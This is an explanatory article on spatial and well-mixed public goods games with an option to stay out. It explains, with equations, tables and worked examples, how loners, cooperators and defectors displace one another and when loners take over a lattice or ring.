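# Loners in spatial public goods games and how they take over networks of cooperators and defectors

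## The public goods game with the option of staying out

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population whose members tend to copy whoever does better. A long-standing problem in the field is why anyone contributes to a shared good that others can enjoy for free. The public goods game models this problem mathematically. In the compulsory version, everyone takes part and decides only whether to contribute. In the voluntary version, players can also decline to take part and receive a small fixed income instead. Researchers call these players loners. When players occupy a lattice or a network and copy their neighbours, loners may die out, coexist with the other players or, under some conditions, replace them all.

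### One round in numbers

*Phase Transitions and Volunteering in Spatial Public Goods Games* (Szabó and Hauert, 2002) describes a typical experiment. An experimenter gives each of four players 10 dollars and invites them to put money into a common pot. The experimenter then doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, regardless of what each contributed. If everyone contributes everything, the pot grows from 40 to 80 dollars and each player leaves with 20. If one player keeps the 10 dollars and the others contribute everything, the pot grows from 30 to 60 dollars and each share is 15. The free-rider then leaves with 25 dollars, while the other three leave with 15.

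Free-riding pays because a contributed dollar brings only 50 cents back to the person who contributed it. Whatever the other three do, a player who keeps the 10 dollars ends the round 5 dollars better off than by paying them in. Four players who all reason this way leave with the 10 dollars they came with, half of what they could have had. (Real players often contribute more than this reasoning predicts.)

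In general, the experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor r and divides it equally among N players, so each unit contributed returns r/N to the contributor. Contributing makes the group richer if r is above 1 but makes the contributor poorer if r is below N, so players face a dilemma when r is between 1 and N. A player who contributes is a cooperator (C), and one who takes part without contributing is a defector (D).

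### Adding the loner

Szabó and Hauert allow each player either to contribute one unit or to contribute nothing, and they add the loner (L) as a third type. If a group contains $n_C$ cooperators and $n_D$ defectors, the payoffs are

$$P_C = \frac{r\,n_C}{n_C+n_D} - 1, \qquad P_D = \frac{r\,n_C}{n_C+n_D}, \qquad P_L = \sigma .$$

These payoffs are gains and losses relative to the starting money. In a group of only cooperators each player earns r − 1, and in a group of only defectors each earns 0. The model sets the loner's income σ between the two, so that 0 < σ < r − 1. Staying out is therefore better than joining a group of defectors and worse than joining a group of cooperators. The table gives the payoffs in several groups of five for r = 3 and σ = 1.

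| Group | Each cooperator | Each defector | Each loner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 C | 2 | – | – |
| 4 C, 1 D | 1.4 | 2.4 | – |
| 4 C, 1 L | 2 | – | 1 |
| 1 C, 4 D | −0.4 | 0.6 | – |
| 5 D | – | 0 | – |
| 1 C, 1 D, 3 L | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 C, 3 L | 2 | – | 1 |
| 1 C, 4 L | 1 | – | 1 |

Loners do not count in the denominator of the formulas, so each loner shrinks the group that shares the pot. Hauert (2005), in *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, writes S for the number of participants and notes that the dilemma relaxes once S falls below r. This happens because contributing instead of free-riding changes a participant's own payoff by r/S − 1. With r = 3, that is a loss of 0.4 when there are five participants and a gain of 0.5 when there are two.

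Within one group, a defector still earns exactly one unit more than a cooperator, however small the group. Wardil and Amaral (2017), in *Cooperation in public goods games*, call it weak altruism when contributing benefits the contributor but benefits a free-rider even more. Players decide whether to imitate another player by comparing what each actually earned, not what either could have earned by acting differently. Cooperators can therefore gain from small groups only if the groups they play in differ, on average, from those defectors play in.

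The last row of the table follows from Szabó and Hauert's rule that a lone participant is treated as a loner, with income σ. Without this rule, the formula would give a solitary cooperator r − 1, as if one person could run a joint enterprise alone. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) defend the rule in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, arguing against an earlier model without it that contributing to a joint effort is a risky investment whose return depends on other people. Under the rule, one cooperator surrounded by loners earns the same as they do. Two cooperators who share a group earn r − 1 each, so cooperation needs at least a pair to get going again among loners.

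### Players on a lattice

In a well-mixed population anyone may meet anyone, whereas the spatial game gives each player a fixed place on a square lattice and a fixed set of neighbours. The four-neighbour (von Neumann) version uses the players to the north, east, south and west, who together with the player form a group of N = 5. The eight-neighbour (Moore) version adds the diagonals, making N = 9. Hauert and Szabó (2003) simulated both in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries*. The lattice has periodic edges, meaning that the last row adjoins the first and the last column adjoins the first, so every player has the same number of neighbours.

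Each player on the four-neighbour lattice belongs to five overlapping groups, one centred on their own site and one on each neighbour's, and should strictly collect a payoff from all five. Szabó and Hauert count only the group centred on the player. They report that this simplification speeds up the simulations and changes the dynamics only slightly.

Strategies spread by imitation. The simulation picks a random player x and a random neighbour y, compares their payoffs, and lets x adopt the strategy of y with probability

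$$W = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left[(P_x - P_y + \tau)/K\right]} .$$

The noise K determines how often players copy a neighbour who earns less, and τ is a small cost of changing strategy. Szabó and Hauert set both to 0.1 in the group game. A defector with three defectors and one loner as neighbours has no cooperator to exploit and earns 0, while the loner earns σ, taken here as 1. If the simulation picks the loner for comparison, which happens one time in four, the exponent is (0 − 1 + 0.1)/0.1 = −9 and the defector becomes a loner with probability 0.9999. When the loner is compared with the defector instead, the exponent is 11 and the loner copies the defector about once in 60,000 comparisons.

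Noise matters much more when payoffs are close together. The probability that a player copies a neighbour is 0.73 if the neighbour earns 0.2 more and 0.27 if both earn the same. Ties are common because every loner earns σ, as does a solitary cooperator among loners. Such a cooperator has no payoff advantage, so whether it first gains a companion or disappears is a matter of chance.

Many later models drop τ. Without it, as K approaches 0, a player always copies a neighbour who earns more, never copies one who earns less, and copies one who earns the same half the time (Shen, Jusup and colleagues, 2020, *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation*). Hauert and Szabó use another rule, under which players switch only to better-paid strategies, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. Thresholds from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even where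 r and σ are the same.

### The two-player version

Much of what researchers know about loners on networks comes from a simpler game, the voluntary prisoner's dilemma, in which each player plays separately with each neighbour. Szabó and Hauert's second paper of 2002, *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*, gives the row player these payoffs:

| | against C | against D | against L |
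|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 1 | 0 | σ |
| **D** | b | 0 | σ |
| **L** | σ | σ | σ |

Here b is the temptation to defect and lies between 1 and 2, while σ lies between 0 and 1. A player's score is the sum of its payoffs against its four neighbours. Each player therefore scores 4 in a population of cooperators, 0 in a population of defectors and 4σ in a population of loners. The paper uses σ = 0.3 throughout, so 4σ is 1.2.

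A loner's partner receives σ because of the lone-participant rule. When one of two players stays out, the other has nobody to play with and gets the fixed income. Shen and colleagues study a variant of the loner, the exiter, whose partners receive nothing.

This matrix is a "weak" prisoner's dilemma because a cooperator facing a defector earns 0, the same as a defector facing a defector. In the general form, the cooperator earns less. The 2025 paper *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* orders the payoffs T > R > σ > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect, R the reward for mutual cooperation, σ the income from staying out, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the sucker's payoff for an exploited cooperator. In another common form, a cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a benefit B. Mutual cooperation then yields B − c, an exploited cooperator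 gets −c and the exploiter gets B. Hauert and Szabó show that a two-player public goods game has exactly these payoffs, with B = r/2 and c = 1 − r/2.

According to Szabó and Fáth's review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, pairwise interactions preserve all the relevant properties of the spatial group games and make the calculations far easier. But the two games differ in how loners affect cooperators. In the group game, a loner doesn't reduce the payoffs of the cooperators around it. Four cooperators earn 2 each in the table above whether the fifth player cooperates or stays out. In the two-player game, a cooperator earns only σ from a loner neighbour, compared with 1 from another cooperator. The games also differ in a well-mixed population, where pairwise play always ends with only loners, while play in larger groups can keep cycling.

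The order in which players update seems to matter less. In *Risk and interaction aversion*, Canova and Arenzon (2017) let all players revise their strategies simultaneously instead of one at a time. The temptation below which loners die out fell from about 1.026 to 1.013, but the results were qualitatively the same.

### Loners and their near relatives

Defectors and loners both contribute nothing, but defectors take a share of the pot, while loners give up any claim to it. *Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game* (2021) compares a loner to someone who quits a secure job, and a defector to someone who stays and deliberately slacks off. Loners need not be idle. Hauert and colleagues suggest that they might collect mushrooms instead of joining the collective hunt, or grow potatoes on their own plot instead of handing it over to a commons that overgrazing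 will probably ruin.

On a lattice, a loner also resembles an empty site, since both can stand between a cooperator and a defector and keep them from playing. Canova and Arenzon included both in one model. An empty site earns nothing, gives its neighbours nothing and stays where it is. A loner earns σ and its neighbours can copy it, so loners, unlike empty sites, can spread across the lattice.

Punishers, unlike loners, take part in the game. In the model of Hauert and colleagues, they contribute like cooperators and then give up more of their payoff to fine each defector in the group. Loners harm defectors only by leaving them fewer people to exploit. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) clarifies how abstaining from punishment differs from abstaining from the game. It models political conflict with a public that declines to punish disruptors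 and also penalises anyone who punishes them. That public displaces the enforcers when only those two types are present, whereas loners lose to cooperators when no other types are present.

Some models let dissatisfied players leave to look for better partners. In *Social cohesion V.S. task cohesion* (2021), one departure dissolves the whole group, and all its members return to a pool from which new groups form. Loners instead keep their place on the lattice and their neighbours, and they earn σ until they copy another player. In Wardil and Amaral's model, players begin in the game and drop out at random between rounds, keeping what they have earned so far.

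### Domains and takeover

After some rounds of imitation, a lattice usually forms domains, which are connected regions where everyone follows the same strategy. The boundary between two domains is called a domain wall. Players copy only their neighbours, so a player in the interior of a domain has no other strategy to copy. Strategies therefore change only at the walls, and a strategy spreads when its walls move outward.

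A takeover occurs when one strategy occupies every site. Physicists call this an absorbing state. As Hauert and colleagues note, imitation changes nothing once everyone is alike, and only mutation (a player trying another strategy at random) can restart the process. An absorbing state can still be vulnerable to other strategies. A single defector placed in a population of cooperators can bring cooperation down if the temptation is high enough, and a pair of cooperators can grow in a population of loners. Small lattices can also reach a takeover when a chance fluctuation wipes out one strategy. In simulations of the plain rock-paper-scissors game, which Szabó and Fáth review, this happens occasionally on a lattice of 10 by 10 sites and rapidly becomes less likely as the lattice grows.

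If r is below 1 + σ, loners win because staying out earns more than belonging to a group of cooperators. The condition σ < r − 1 rules this case out, so a population of cooperators would earn more than a population of loners. Players copy success, and according to Hauert's account of the lattice game, cooperators would displace loners if there were no defectors. It remains to explain when loners can still take over the whole network, despite earning less than they would from mutual cooperation.

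## Why each strategy can displace another, and what happens without space

Loners can spread despite earning less than a population of cooperators would, because players copy whoever earns more at the moment, and among defectors that is the loner. The three strategies behave like rock, paper and scissors: defectors displace cooperators, loners displace defectors, and cooperators displace loners. Researchers call this cyclic dominance. In many rock-paper-scissors models, the modeller writes the cycle into the payoffs. For instance, *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2009) discusses a version in which the winner of each encounter gets +1 and the loser −s. In the voluntary public goods game, the cycle instead follows from how a group divides the pot, and each displacement has its own conditions.

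### The conditions for each displacement

**Defectors displace cooperators if r is below N.** In a population without loners, every group has N participants. A single defector among cooperators earns r(N − 1)/N, while cooperators in the other groups earn r − 1. With N = 5 and r = 3, the defector earns 2.4 and those cooperators earn 2. The defector's advantage is 1 − r/N, regardless of how many players defect.

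**Loners displace defectors if σ is above 0 and cooperators are scarce.** The participants in a group earn (r − 1)f on average, where f is the fraction of them who cooperate. Loners therefore become more common when f is below σ/(r − 1), which is one half for r = 3 and σ = 1. *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2001) derives this condition for random groups. The condition doesn't depend on N or on the number of loners.

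**Cooperators displace loners if σ is below r − 1 and at least two cooperators meet.** A single cooperator earns the same as a loner, but two who meet earn r − 1 each. In the same example, that is 2, compared with the loner's 1.

If defectors are present, cooperators also have to earn more than the defectors. They can do so on average, even though a defector earns one unit more than a cooperator in any group they share. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, explain this by Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group reverses in the overall average. In their example, r is 5 and there are two groups of ten. One has eight cooperators earning 3 each and two defectors earning 4 each, and the other has two cooperators earning nothing and eight defectors earning 1 each. Defectors earn 1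 more than cooperators in both groups, but cooperators average 2.4 and defectors 1.6 because most of the cooperators are in the richer group.

Loners create this situation by making groups small. Suppose r = 3 and so many players stay out that only two take part in each game. If the partner cooperates, a player earns 2 by contributing and 1.5 by defecting. If the partner defects, a player earns 0.5 by contributing and 0 by defecting. A player therefore earns half a unit more by contributing in either case, even though the defector in a mixed pair earns 1.5 and the cooperator only 0.5.

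### Equations for a well-mixed population

To find out where the three displacements lead, Hauert and colleagues considered a very large population from which chance alone picks the N members of each group. Let x, y and z be the shares of cooperators, defectors and loners, and let $\bar P$ be the average payoff in the population. The shares then follow the replicator equations:

$$\dot x = x\,(P_C-\bar P), \qquad \dot y = y\,(P_D-\bar P), \qquad \dot z = z\,(\sigma-\bar P).$$

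In these equations, a strategy spreads if it earns more than the population average. They describe players who follow the same imitation rule as in Hauert and Szabó's lattice simulations, except that each player compares itself with a random member of the whole population.

The payoffs are now averages over all the groups a player might land in. With f = x/(x + y), they are

$$P_D = \sigma z^{N-1} + r f\left[1-\frac{1-z^N}{N(1-z)}\right], \qquad P_C = P_D - F(z).$$

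The term $\sigma z^{N-1}$ covers the case in which all N − 1 co-players are loners and the player receives σ. The rest of the expression covers games that take place. In a group of S participants, each of a defector's S − 1 co-players contributes with probability f, and each contribution adds r/S to the defector's payoff.

F(z) is the average advantage of defectors over cooperators:

$$F(z)=\sum_{S=2}^{N}\left(1-\frac{r}{S}\right)\binom{N-1}{S-1}(1-z)^{S-1}z^{N-S} = 1+(r-1)z^{N-1}-\frac{r}{N}\,\frac{1-z^N}{1-z}.$$

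Each term in the sum is the net cost of contributing in a group of S, weighted by the probability of landing in such a group. F depends on the share of loners but not on σ or on the mix of cooperators and defectors. This allows Hauert and colleagues to reduce the system to two equations:

$$\dot f = -f(1-f)\,F(z), \qquad \dot z = \left[\sigma-(r-1)f\right]z(1-z)(1-z^{N-1}).$$

Cooperators gain on defectors when F is negative, and loners gain on participants when f is below σ/(r − 1).

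### Why loners take over when r is 2 or less

If r is at most 2, even players in a pair, the smallest group that can play, never get back more from their own contribution than they put in, so no term in the sum for F is negative. Defectors then earn more than cooperators on average, however many loners there are, and f keeps falling. Once f drops below σ/(r − 1), loners spread until they take over the population.

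Pairwise games always end with only loners. A two-player public goods game is a dilemma only if r lies between 1 and 2, which is below the threshold. More loners make games rarer, but each game still has two players. The temptation form of the game leads to the same result. Defectors earn more than cooperators only when they meet a cooperator, which puts them ahead by an average of (b − 1)x per encounter as long as any cooperators remain. Szabó and Hauert report that the population ends up with only loners whatever the starting mix or parameters. Cooperators can survive in pairwise games when players keep the same neighbours, as they do on a lattice.

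### Why the population cycles when r is above 2

If r is above 2, cooperators do better than defectors in pairs, and F becomes negative when loners are common enough. Hauert and colleagues prove that F changes sign exactly once as the share of loners rises from 0 to 1. For N = 5 and r = 3, setting F to zero and dividing out the root at z = 1 leaves

$$7z^3+4z^2+z=2,$$

which gives z ≈ 0.461. The group sizes confirm this. At that share of loners, a participant lands in a pair 21% of the time, where contributing gains 0.5. Groups of three make no difference. Groups of four, where contributing costs 0.25, come up 29% of the time, and groups of five, where it costs 0.4, come up 8% of the time. The gains and losses both come to about 0.106 and cancel out. The rule of thumb from Hauert, that the dilemma relaxes once groups are smaller than r, is close to this exact result, since a participant's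 group has 3.2 members on average at the balance point.

With σ = 1, the share of loners stays constant when half of the participants cooperate. The population therefore has an equilibrium, which Hauert and colleagues call Q, at about 46% loners, 27% cooperators and 27% defectors.

A population that starts elsewhere circles around Q. When there are few loners, groups are large and defectors gain on cooperators. Once cooperators make up less than half of the participants, staying out yields a higher payoff than taking part, and loners spread. When loners pass 46%, groups are small enough for cooperators to gain on defectors. Eventually cooperators are the majority of participants again, so taking part yields the higher payoff and groups grow.

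These cycles neither widen nor shrink, because the quantity

$$H=\sigma\ln f+(r-1-\sigma)\ln(1-f)+\int\frac{F(z)}{z(1-z)(1-z^{N-1})}\,dz$$

keeps its starting value, like the energy of a frictionless pendulum. H has its maximum at Q and falls without limit towards the edges, so every path that starts with all three strategies closes on itself. Loners neither die out nor take over. Over a full cycle, however, each strategy earns σ on average, so players do no better in the long run than if everyone had stayed out.

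*The Dynamics of Public Goods* (Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund, 2004) shows that making the public good more productive, by raising r, increases the share of defectors at the equilibrium Q and doesn't help cooperators. For N = 5 and σ = 1, raising r from 3 to 4 cuts loners from 46% to 20% and raises defectors from 27% to 53%, while cooperators stay at about 27%. Raising the loner's income increases the share of cooperators at the expense of defectors and leaves the share of loners unchanged. Larger groups move Q towards a population made up entirely of loners.

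The closed cycles also depend on how players learn. In the 2002 paper, Hauert and colleagues simulated 5,000 players who always copied a player with a higher payoff, however small the difference, and the population settled into stable oscillations. If players instead switch to whichever strategy is best against the current population, the oscillations die down and the three strategies coexist in fixed proportions.

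*Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation* (Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen, 2025) extends the model by changing only whom players can copy. It divides the population into two communities whose members play together but imitate only within their own community. Everyone faces the same payoffs, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors changes at the same relative rate in both communities, and any initial difference between the two ratios persists. In one run, with groups of seven and r = 4, both communities settled into a stable mix. In another, 80% of the smaller community defected at the start, and the population moved towards the extreme rock-paper-scissors cycle, in which each strategy in turn almost disappears. Imitation within communities can therefore stop the cycling, but it doesn't increase cooperation, since the overall share of cooperators in the stable mix was the same as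 at Q.

### How stable is a population of loners?

A single cooperator among loners earns no more than they do, so its growth rate is zero. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* contrasts this with a strict rock-paper-scissors cycle, in which the invading strategy grows at a positive rate however rare it is.

Cooperators grow faster as they become more common, because they meet each other more often. If there are no defectors and cooperators make up a small share x of the population, each cooperator's growth rate is about (r − 1 − σ)(N − 1)x. The table gives results from the replicator equations for all three displacements, with N = 5, r = 3, σ = 1 and time in the equations' units.

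| Newcomers | Existing population | Growth rate when rare | Time to grow from 0.1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defectors | Cooperators | 0.4 | 17 |
| Loners | Defectors | 1 | 7 |
| Cooperators | Loners | 4x | 254 |

Most of those 254 time units pass while cooperators are still very rare. If they start at 1% instead of 0.1%, they need only about 28. A population whose cycles take it close to all loners therefore spends most of its time there.

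A lone defector among loners also earns σ, so neither newcomer starts with an advantage or disadvantage. A small disturbance can therefore set off a brief burst of cooperation in an all-loner population, even when r is below 2. For r = 1.8 and σ = 0.5, participants do better than loners as long as more than 62.5% of them cooperate. If a few loners start to participate and nine in ten of them cooperate, participation spreads for a while. Defectors gain on cooperators throughout, however, and the population returns to all loners, as it always does in an infinite population when r is at most 2.

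### Finite populations with rare mutation

The closed cycles assume an infinite population. In a finite one, chance moves the population from one cycle to another, and no force brings it back. Traulsen and Hauert show this for the rock-paper-scissors game with equal wins and losses, which also has closed cycles. Chance pushes a finite population outward on average, by an amount per update that is inversely proportional to the square of the population size. Eventually one strategy dies out, then another, and the remaining one can be displaced only if a player tries a different strategy.

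If such mutations are rare enough, each mutant either takes over or disappears before the next one appears. The population is then almost always uniform and jumps between all cooperators, all defectors and all loners. Traulsen and Hauert calculate how long it stays in each state when players always copy those who earn more. A single defector is certain to take over a population of cooperators, as is a single loner among defectors. A single cooperator takes over a population of loners with probability one half, because it earns the same as they do and is as likely to disappear as to gain its first imitator. Once there are two cooperators, they are certain to take over.

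Half of all mutations produce the type that can invade, so the population leaves the all-cooperator and all-defector states after an average of two mutations each. It leaves the all-loner state after an average of four. It therefore spends a quarter of its time as all cooperators, a quarter as all defectors and half as all loners. Without loners, it would spend nearly all its time as all defectors.

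These proportions hold whenever r is below N and σ is between 0 and r − 1. The threshold at r = 2 no longer matters because it comes from competition among all three strategies, and here no more than two are ever present at once. Even pairs don't stay all loners permanently if mutations keep occurring.

The proportions shift when payoffs have a weaker influence on imitation. Hauert and colleagues calculated them in *Via Freedom to Coercion* for 100 players with N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1. Without punishers in the model, the population spent 48% of its time as all loners, 39% as all cooperators and 13% as all defectors. Defectors had the smallest share because loners replaced them so readily. A single loner took over a population of defectors with probability 0.25, compared with 0.08 for a defector among cooperators and 0.07 for a cooperator among loners. Each probability would be 0.01 if payoffs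 had no effect.

Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008), in *Mutation—selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, studied the opposite extreme, weak selection, where payoffs barely affect who copies whom and each strategy's average share stays close to one third. In their example, two cooperators earn 10 each and two defectors earn 2 each. In a mixed pair, the defector earns 11 and the cooperator earns 1. With only these two strategies, defectors are more common than cooperators at any mutation rate. Adding loners, where both players in any pair that includes a loner earn 0, makes cooperators more common than defectors if mutation is rare.

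A strategy's average share depends on how it fares against every other strategy. When mutation is rare, Antal and colleagues score strategy k against strategy i as $a_{kk}+a_{ki}-a_{ik}-a_{ii}$, where $a_{ki}$ is what k earns from i. Cooperators score −2 against defectors and +10 against loners, for a total of 8. Defectors score +2 against each of the other strategies, for a total of 4. Defectors gain the advantage once the population size times the mutation probability exceeds 2, because frequent mutation keeps all three strategies present and defectors always have cooperators to exploit.

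These loners earn less than defectors earn against each other, so the example has no cyclic dominance. The same formula also applies to the temptation game, where loners displace defectors. In that game, under rare mutation, cooperators are more common than defectors if b is below 1.5, for any σ.

### Which strategies and mutations to include

These long-run averages depend on which mutations the modeller allows and how often, even when all mutations are rare. The calculations above assume that a loner is as likely to try the game as a participant is to drop out. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, question this assumption because cautious players may hesitate to enter a risky game. In a model with punishers, they found that if loners rarely try other strategies, the population can spend most of its time as all loners. Under strong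 selection, this happens only if the population is small enough, because punishers become harder to displace as the population grows. In the three-strategy game with strong selection, if loners try something new one tenth as often as other players, the time the population spends as all loners rises from 50% to 91%.

The outcome also depends on which strategies the model includes. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) argue that modellers often select a few strategies by hand and thereby favour the result they want to explain. Their example is the voluntary game with punishment, which originally had four strategies: cooperators, defectors, loners and punishers. Two of the four contribute, so cooperation has an advantage even if payoffs make no difference. If players can choose separately whether to punish cooperators, defectors and loners, there are 24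 strategies, and cooperation collapses. If loners can neither punish nor be punished, nine strategies remain, and under strong selection cooperation is as common as in the original version.

García and Traulsen also warn against leaving out strategies that always earn less than another strategy. Leaving them out is harmless in classical game theory, but under weak selection they can change the result, as loners do in Antal and colleagues' example.

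The plain voluntary game is less open to this criticism because players who act unconditionally and can't punish can only contribute, free-ride or stay out. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* describes earlier work on loners who also punish contributors, which protects these loners from invasion by cooperators. A population of such loners would be much harder to displace than one whose members only receive σ.

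## How the boundary between two strategies moves on a ring

In a well-mixed population, the two-player game always ends with only loners. When players keep the same neighbours, the outcome depends on how fast each strategy advances at the domain walls. This is easiest to calculate on a ring, where each player plays the game with two neighbours. Each domain is an unbroken row of players with the same strategy, and a wall lies between two adjacent players with different strategies. The wall has no corners or curves, so its average speed is enough to describe its motion.

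### The speed of a single wall

*Optional games on cycles and complete graphs* (Jeong, Oh and colleagues, 2014) calculates this speed for two update rules. Suppose strategy X is on the left of the boundary and Y is on the right, and let $a_{XY}$ be what X earns from Y. The two players at the boundary each have one neighbour of each type, so the X player earns $a_{XX}+a_{XY}$ and the Y player earns $a_{YX}+a_{YY}$. A player's fitness is $e^{w\cdot\text{payoff}}$, where w is the strength of selection.

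Under birth-death updating, each update picks one player to reproduce, with probability proportional to fitness, and the offspring replaces a random neighbour. X advances if the X player at the wall reproduces and its offspring lands on the Y side, which it does half the time. If w is small, fitness is close to 1 + w times the payoff. Over one generation, meaning as many updates as there are players, the expected advance minus the expected retreat is

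$$v_{XY}=\tfrac12\left[1+w(a_{XX}+a_{XY})\right]-\tfrac12\left[1+w(a_{YX}+a_{YY})\right]=\tfrac{w}{2}\,(a_{XX}+a_{XY}-a_{YX}-a_{YY}).$$

The result is in sites per generation, and X advances if it is positive.

Death-birth updating reverses the order. A random player dies, and the two neighbours compete for the empty site in proportion to their fitness. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) also interprets this rule as social learning, in which a random player reconsiders and copies a neighbour with probability proportional to fitness. X advances when the Y player at the wall dies. The competitors are then the X player at the wall and the Y player one site further back, who has two Y neighbours and earns $2a_{YY}$. For small w, a competitor wins with probability one half plus w/4 times its payoff advantage. The same reasoning applies when the X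 player at the wall dies, and the difference is

$$v_{XY}=\tfrac{w}{4}\,(3a_{XX}+a_{XY}-a_{YX}-3a_{YY}).$$

A strategy's payoff from playing with its own kind counts three times as much toward moving the boundary as its payoff from playing with the other strategy, because players behind the boundary also compete.

The imitation rule from the lattice models behaves like birth-death updating because it compares only the two players at the wall. If Δ is the difference between their payoffs and there is no penalty for switching strategies, the wall moves at ½ tanh(Δ/2K) sites per generation. When the noise K is large, this is the birth-death formula with w = 1/(2K). When K is very small, every wall moves at about half a site per generation, however small the payoff difference.

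### The three kinds of wall

The payoffs of the optional prisoner's dilemma give the following speeds.

| Advance | Birth-death, in units of w/2 | Death-birth, in units of w/4 |
|---|---|---|
| C into L | R − σ | 3(R − σ) |
| L into D | σ − P | 3(σ − P) |
| D into C | T + P − R − S | T + 3P − 3R − S |

Under either rule, loners push back a domain of cooperators only if σ exceeds R, and the voluntary game assumes that it does not. Loners can therefore take over a ring with a wide domain of cooperators only if defectors remove the cooperators first or the cooperators die out by chance.

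The wall between defectors and cooperators is the only one whose direction depends on the update rule. In the donation game with benefit B and cost c, the payoffs are R = B − c, S = −c, T = B and P = 0, and defectors advance at 2c units under birth-death updating. Gelimson, Cremer and Frey (2013) explain in *Mobility, fitness collection, and the breakdown of cooperation* that cooperators have no protection here because the cooperator and the defector at the wall each have one cooperating and one defecting neighbour, so they receive the same benefits but only the cooperator bears the costs. In their one-dimensional simulations, cooperators could survive only if fitness also depended on past payoffs, because a cooperator who had spent a long time inside a cooperator domain then reached the wall with a high average payoff.

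Under death-birth updating, the defectors' speed is 4c − 2B, in units of w/4, so they retreat if B is above 2c. The cooperator at the wall earns B − 2c and competes for a site with a defector behind the wall who earns nothing. The cooperator is more likely to win the site whenever B − 2c is positive.

*Mixed updating in structured populations* (Brewster, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies populations in which each update follows the death-birth rule with probability δ and the birth-death rule otherwise. Averaging the boundary's speeds under the two rules gives (w/2)(δB − 2c) as the speed at which cooperators advance on defectors. With B = 4 and c = 1, cooperators advance if more than half of the updates are death-birth.

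### A ring with three equal domains

The speeds of individual walls don't show which strategy takes over when all three are present. The following calculation applies Jeong and colleagues' birth-death formula to a ring divided into three equal domains. They don't report this result themselves.

Each domain gains ground at one wall and loses it at the other. In units of w/2, the net growth rates in the donation game are

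$$\text{C: } R-\sigma-2c,\qquad \text{L: } 2\sigma-R,\qquad \text{D: } 2c-\sigma .$$

They add up to zero because the ring has a fixed number of sites. The table gives four cases, all with c = 1.

| B | σ | Growth of C | Growth of L | Growth of D | Vanishes first | Takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −2 | +1.5 | L | D |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | +1 | 0 | C | L |
| 6 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | D | C |
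| 6 | 2 | +1 | −1 | 0 | L | D |

Once the first strategy vanishes, one of the remaining two always displaces the other. Because dominance is cyclic, the winner is the strategy that the vanished one used to displace.

With B = 4 and σ = 0.5, cooperators overrun loners five times as fast as loners overrun defectors. The loners disappear, and nothing then stops the defectors from spreading. Raising σ to 2 slows the cooperators' advance on loners and speeds up the loners' advance on defectors, so the cooperators disappear and loners take over.

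A larger benefit from cooperation can help defectors. With σ = 2, raising B from 4 to 6 changes the winner from loners to defectors, because cooperators displace loners so quickly that the loners vanish first. For cooperators to win, σ must also be higher, as in the third row, so that loners last long enough to eliminate the defectors.

In general, when the strategies start with domains of equal size, loners win if B is below 5c and σ is above 2(B − 2c)/3. Cooperators win if B is above 5c and σ is above (B + c)/3. Defectors win if σ is below the relevant threshold. In a two-player public goods game, where B = r/2 and c = 1 − r/2, loners win if r is below 5/3 and σ is above r − 4/3. Since σ must also be below r − 1, the payoff from mutual cooperation, loners take over only if their income from staying out, σ, is within 1/3 of that payoff.

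Only one domain shrinks in each case in the table, so the starting sizes don't affect the winner, but they matter when two domains shrink. With B = 4, c = 1 and σ = 1.4, the cooperators' domain shrinks at a rate of 0.4 and the loners' at 0.2. Loners win if the domains start out equal, but if the cooperators' domain starts out more than twice as long as the loners', the loners vanish first and defectors win.

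The update rule matters even more. All four cases have B above 2c, so under death-birth updating cooperators would advance against both defectors and loners and take over. Under that rule, when the strategies start with domains of equal size, loners can win only if B is below 11c/7 and σ is above (8B − 10c)/9.

These calculations assume weak selection, wide domains and little random movement of the walls. Selection is weak when w times the payoffs is small, which makes fitness nearly linear in payoff. Domains must be wide because the formula assumes that the players next to the wall have neighbours of their own kind behind them. A single cooperator among loners, for example, has no such neighbours.

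Chance moves a wall by about √t sites in t generations, while selection moves it by an average distance proportional to t, so selection dominates only over long distances. With w = 0.01 and domains of 10,000 players, the loners in the first row lose 0.01 sites per generation and vanish after about a million generations. Random movement changes the width of a domain by about 1,400 sites in that time, which is too little to make a different outcome likely. With domains of 100 players, chance could easily eliminate another strategy before the loners.

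### Rings with many domains

If players start with random strategies, the ring has many small domains instead of three large ones. Frachebourg, Krapivsky and Ben-Naim, in *Spatial organization in cyclic Lotka-Volterra systems*, study this case in a rock-paper-scissors model in which all three strategies displace each other at the same rate. Two walls that move towards each other disappear when they meet, and the domains on either side join. If a wall catches up with another moving in the same direction, the two merge into one that moves the opposite way. This merger also happens in the three-domain ring, where all three walls at first move in the same direction. When the loners vanish, the walls on either side of them merge into a wall between defectors and cooperators. This wall moves the opposite way, so defectors now invade the cooperators from both sides.

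Each collision eliminates a domain, so the remaining ones get longer. Frachebourg and colleagues find that the average length grows as $t^{1/2}$ if all sites update simultaneously and as $t^{3/4}$ if they update one at a time. Walls that move in the same direction stay the same distance apart under simultaneous updates, but when sites update one at a time, the walls' speeds fluctuate, so these walls can also collide with each other.

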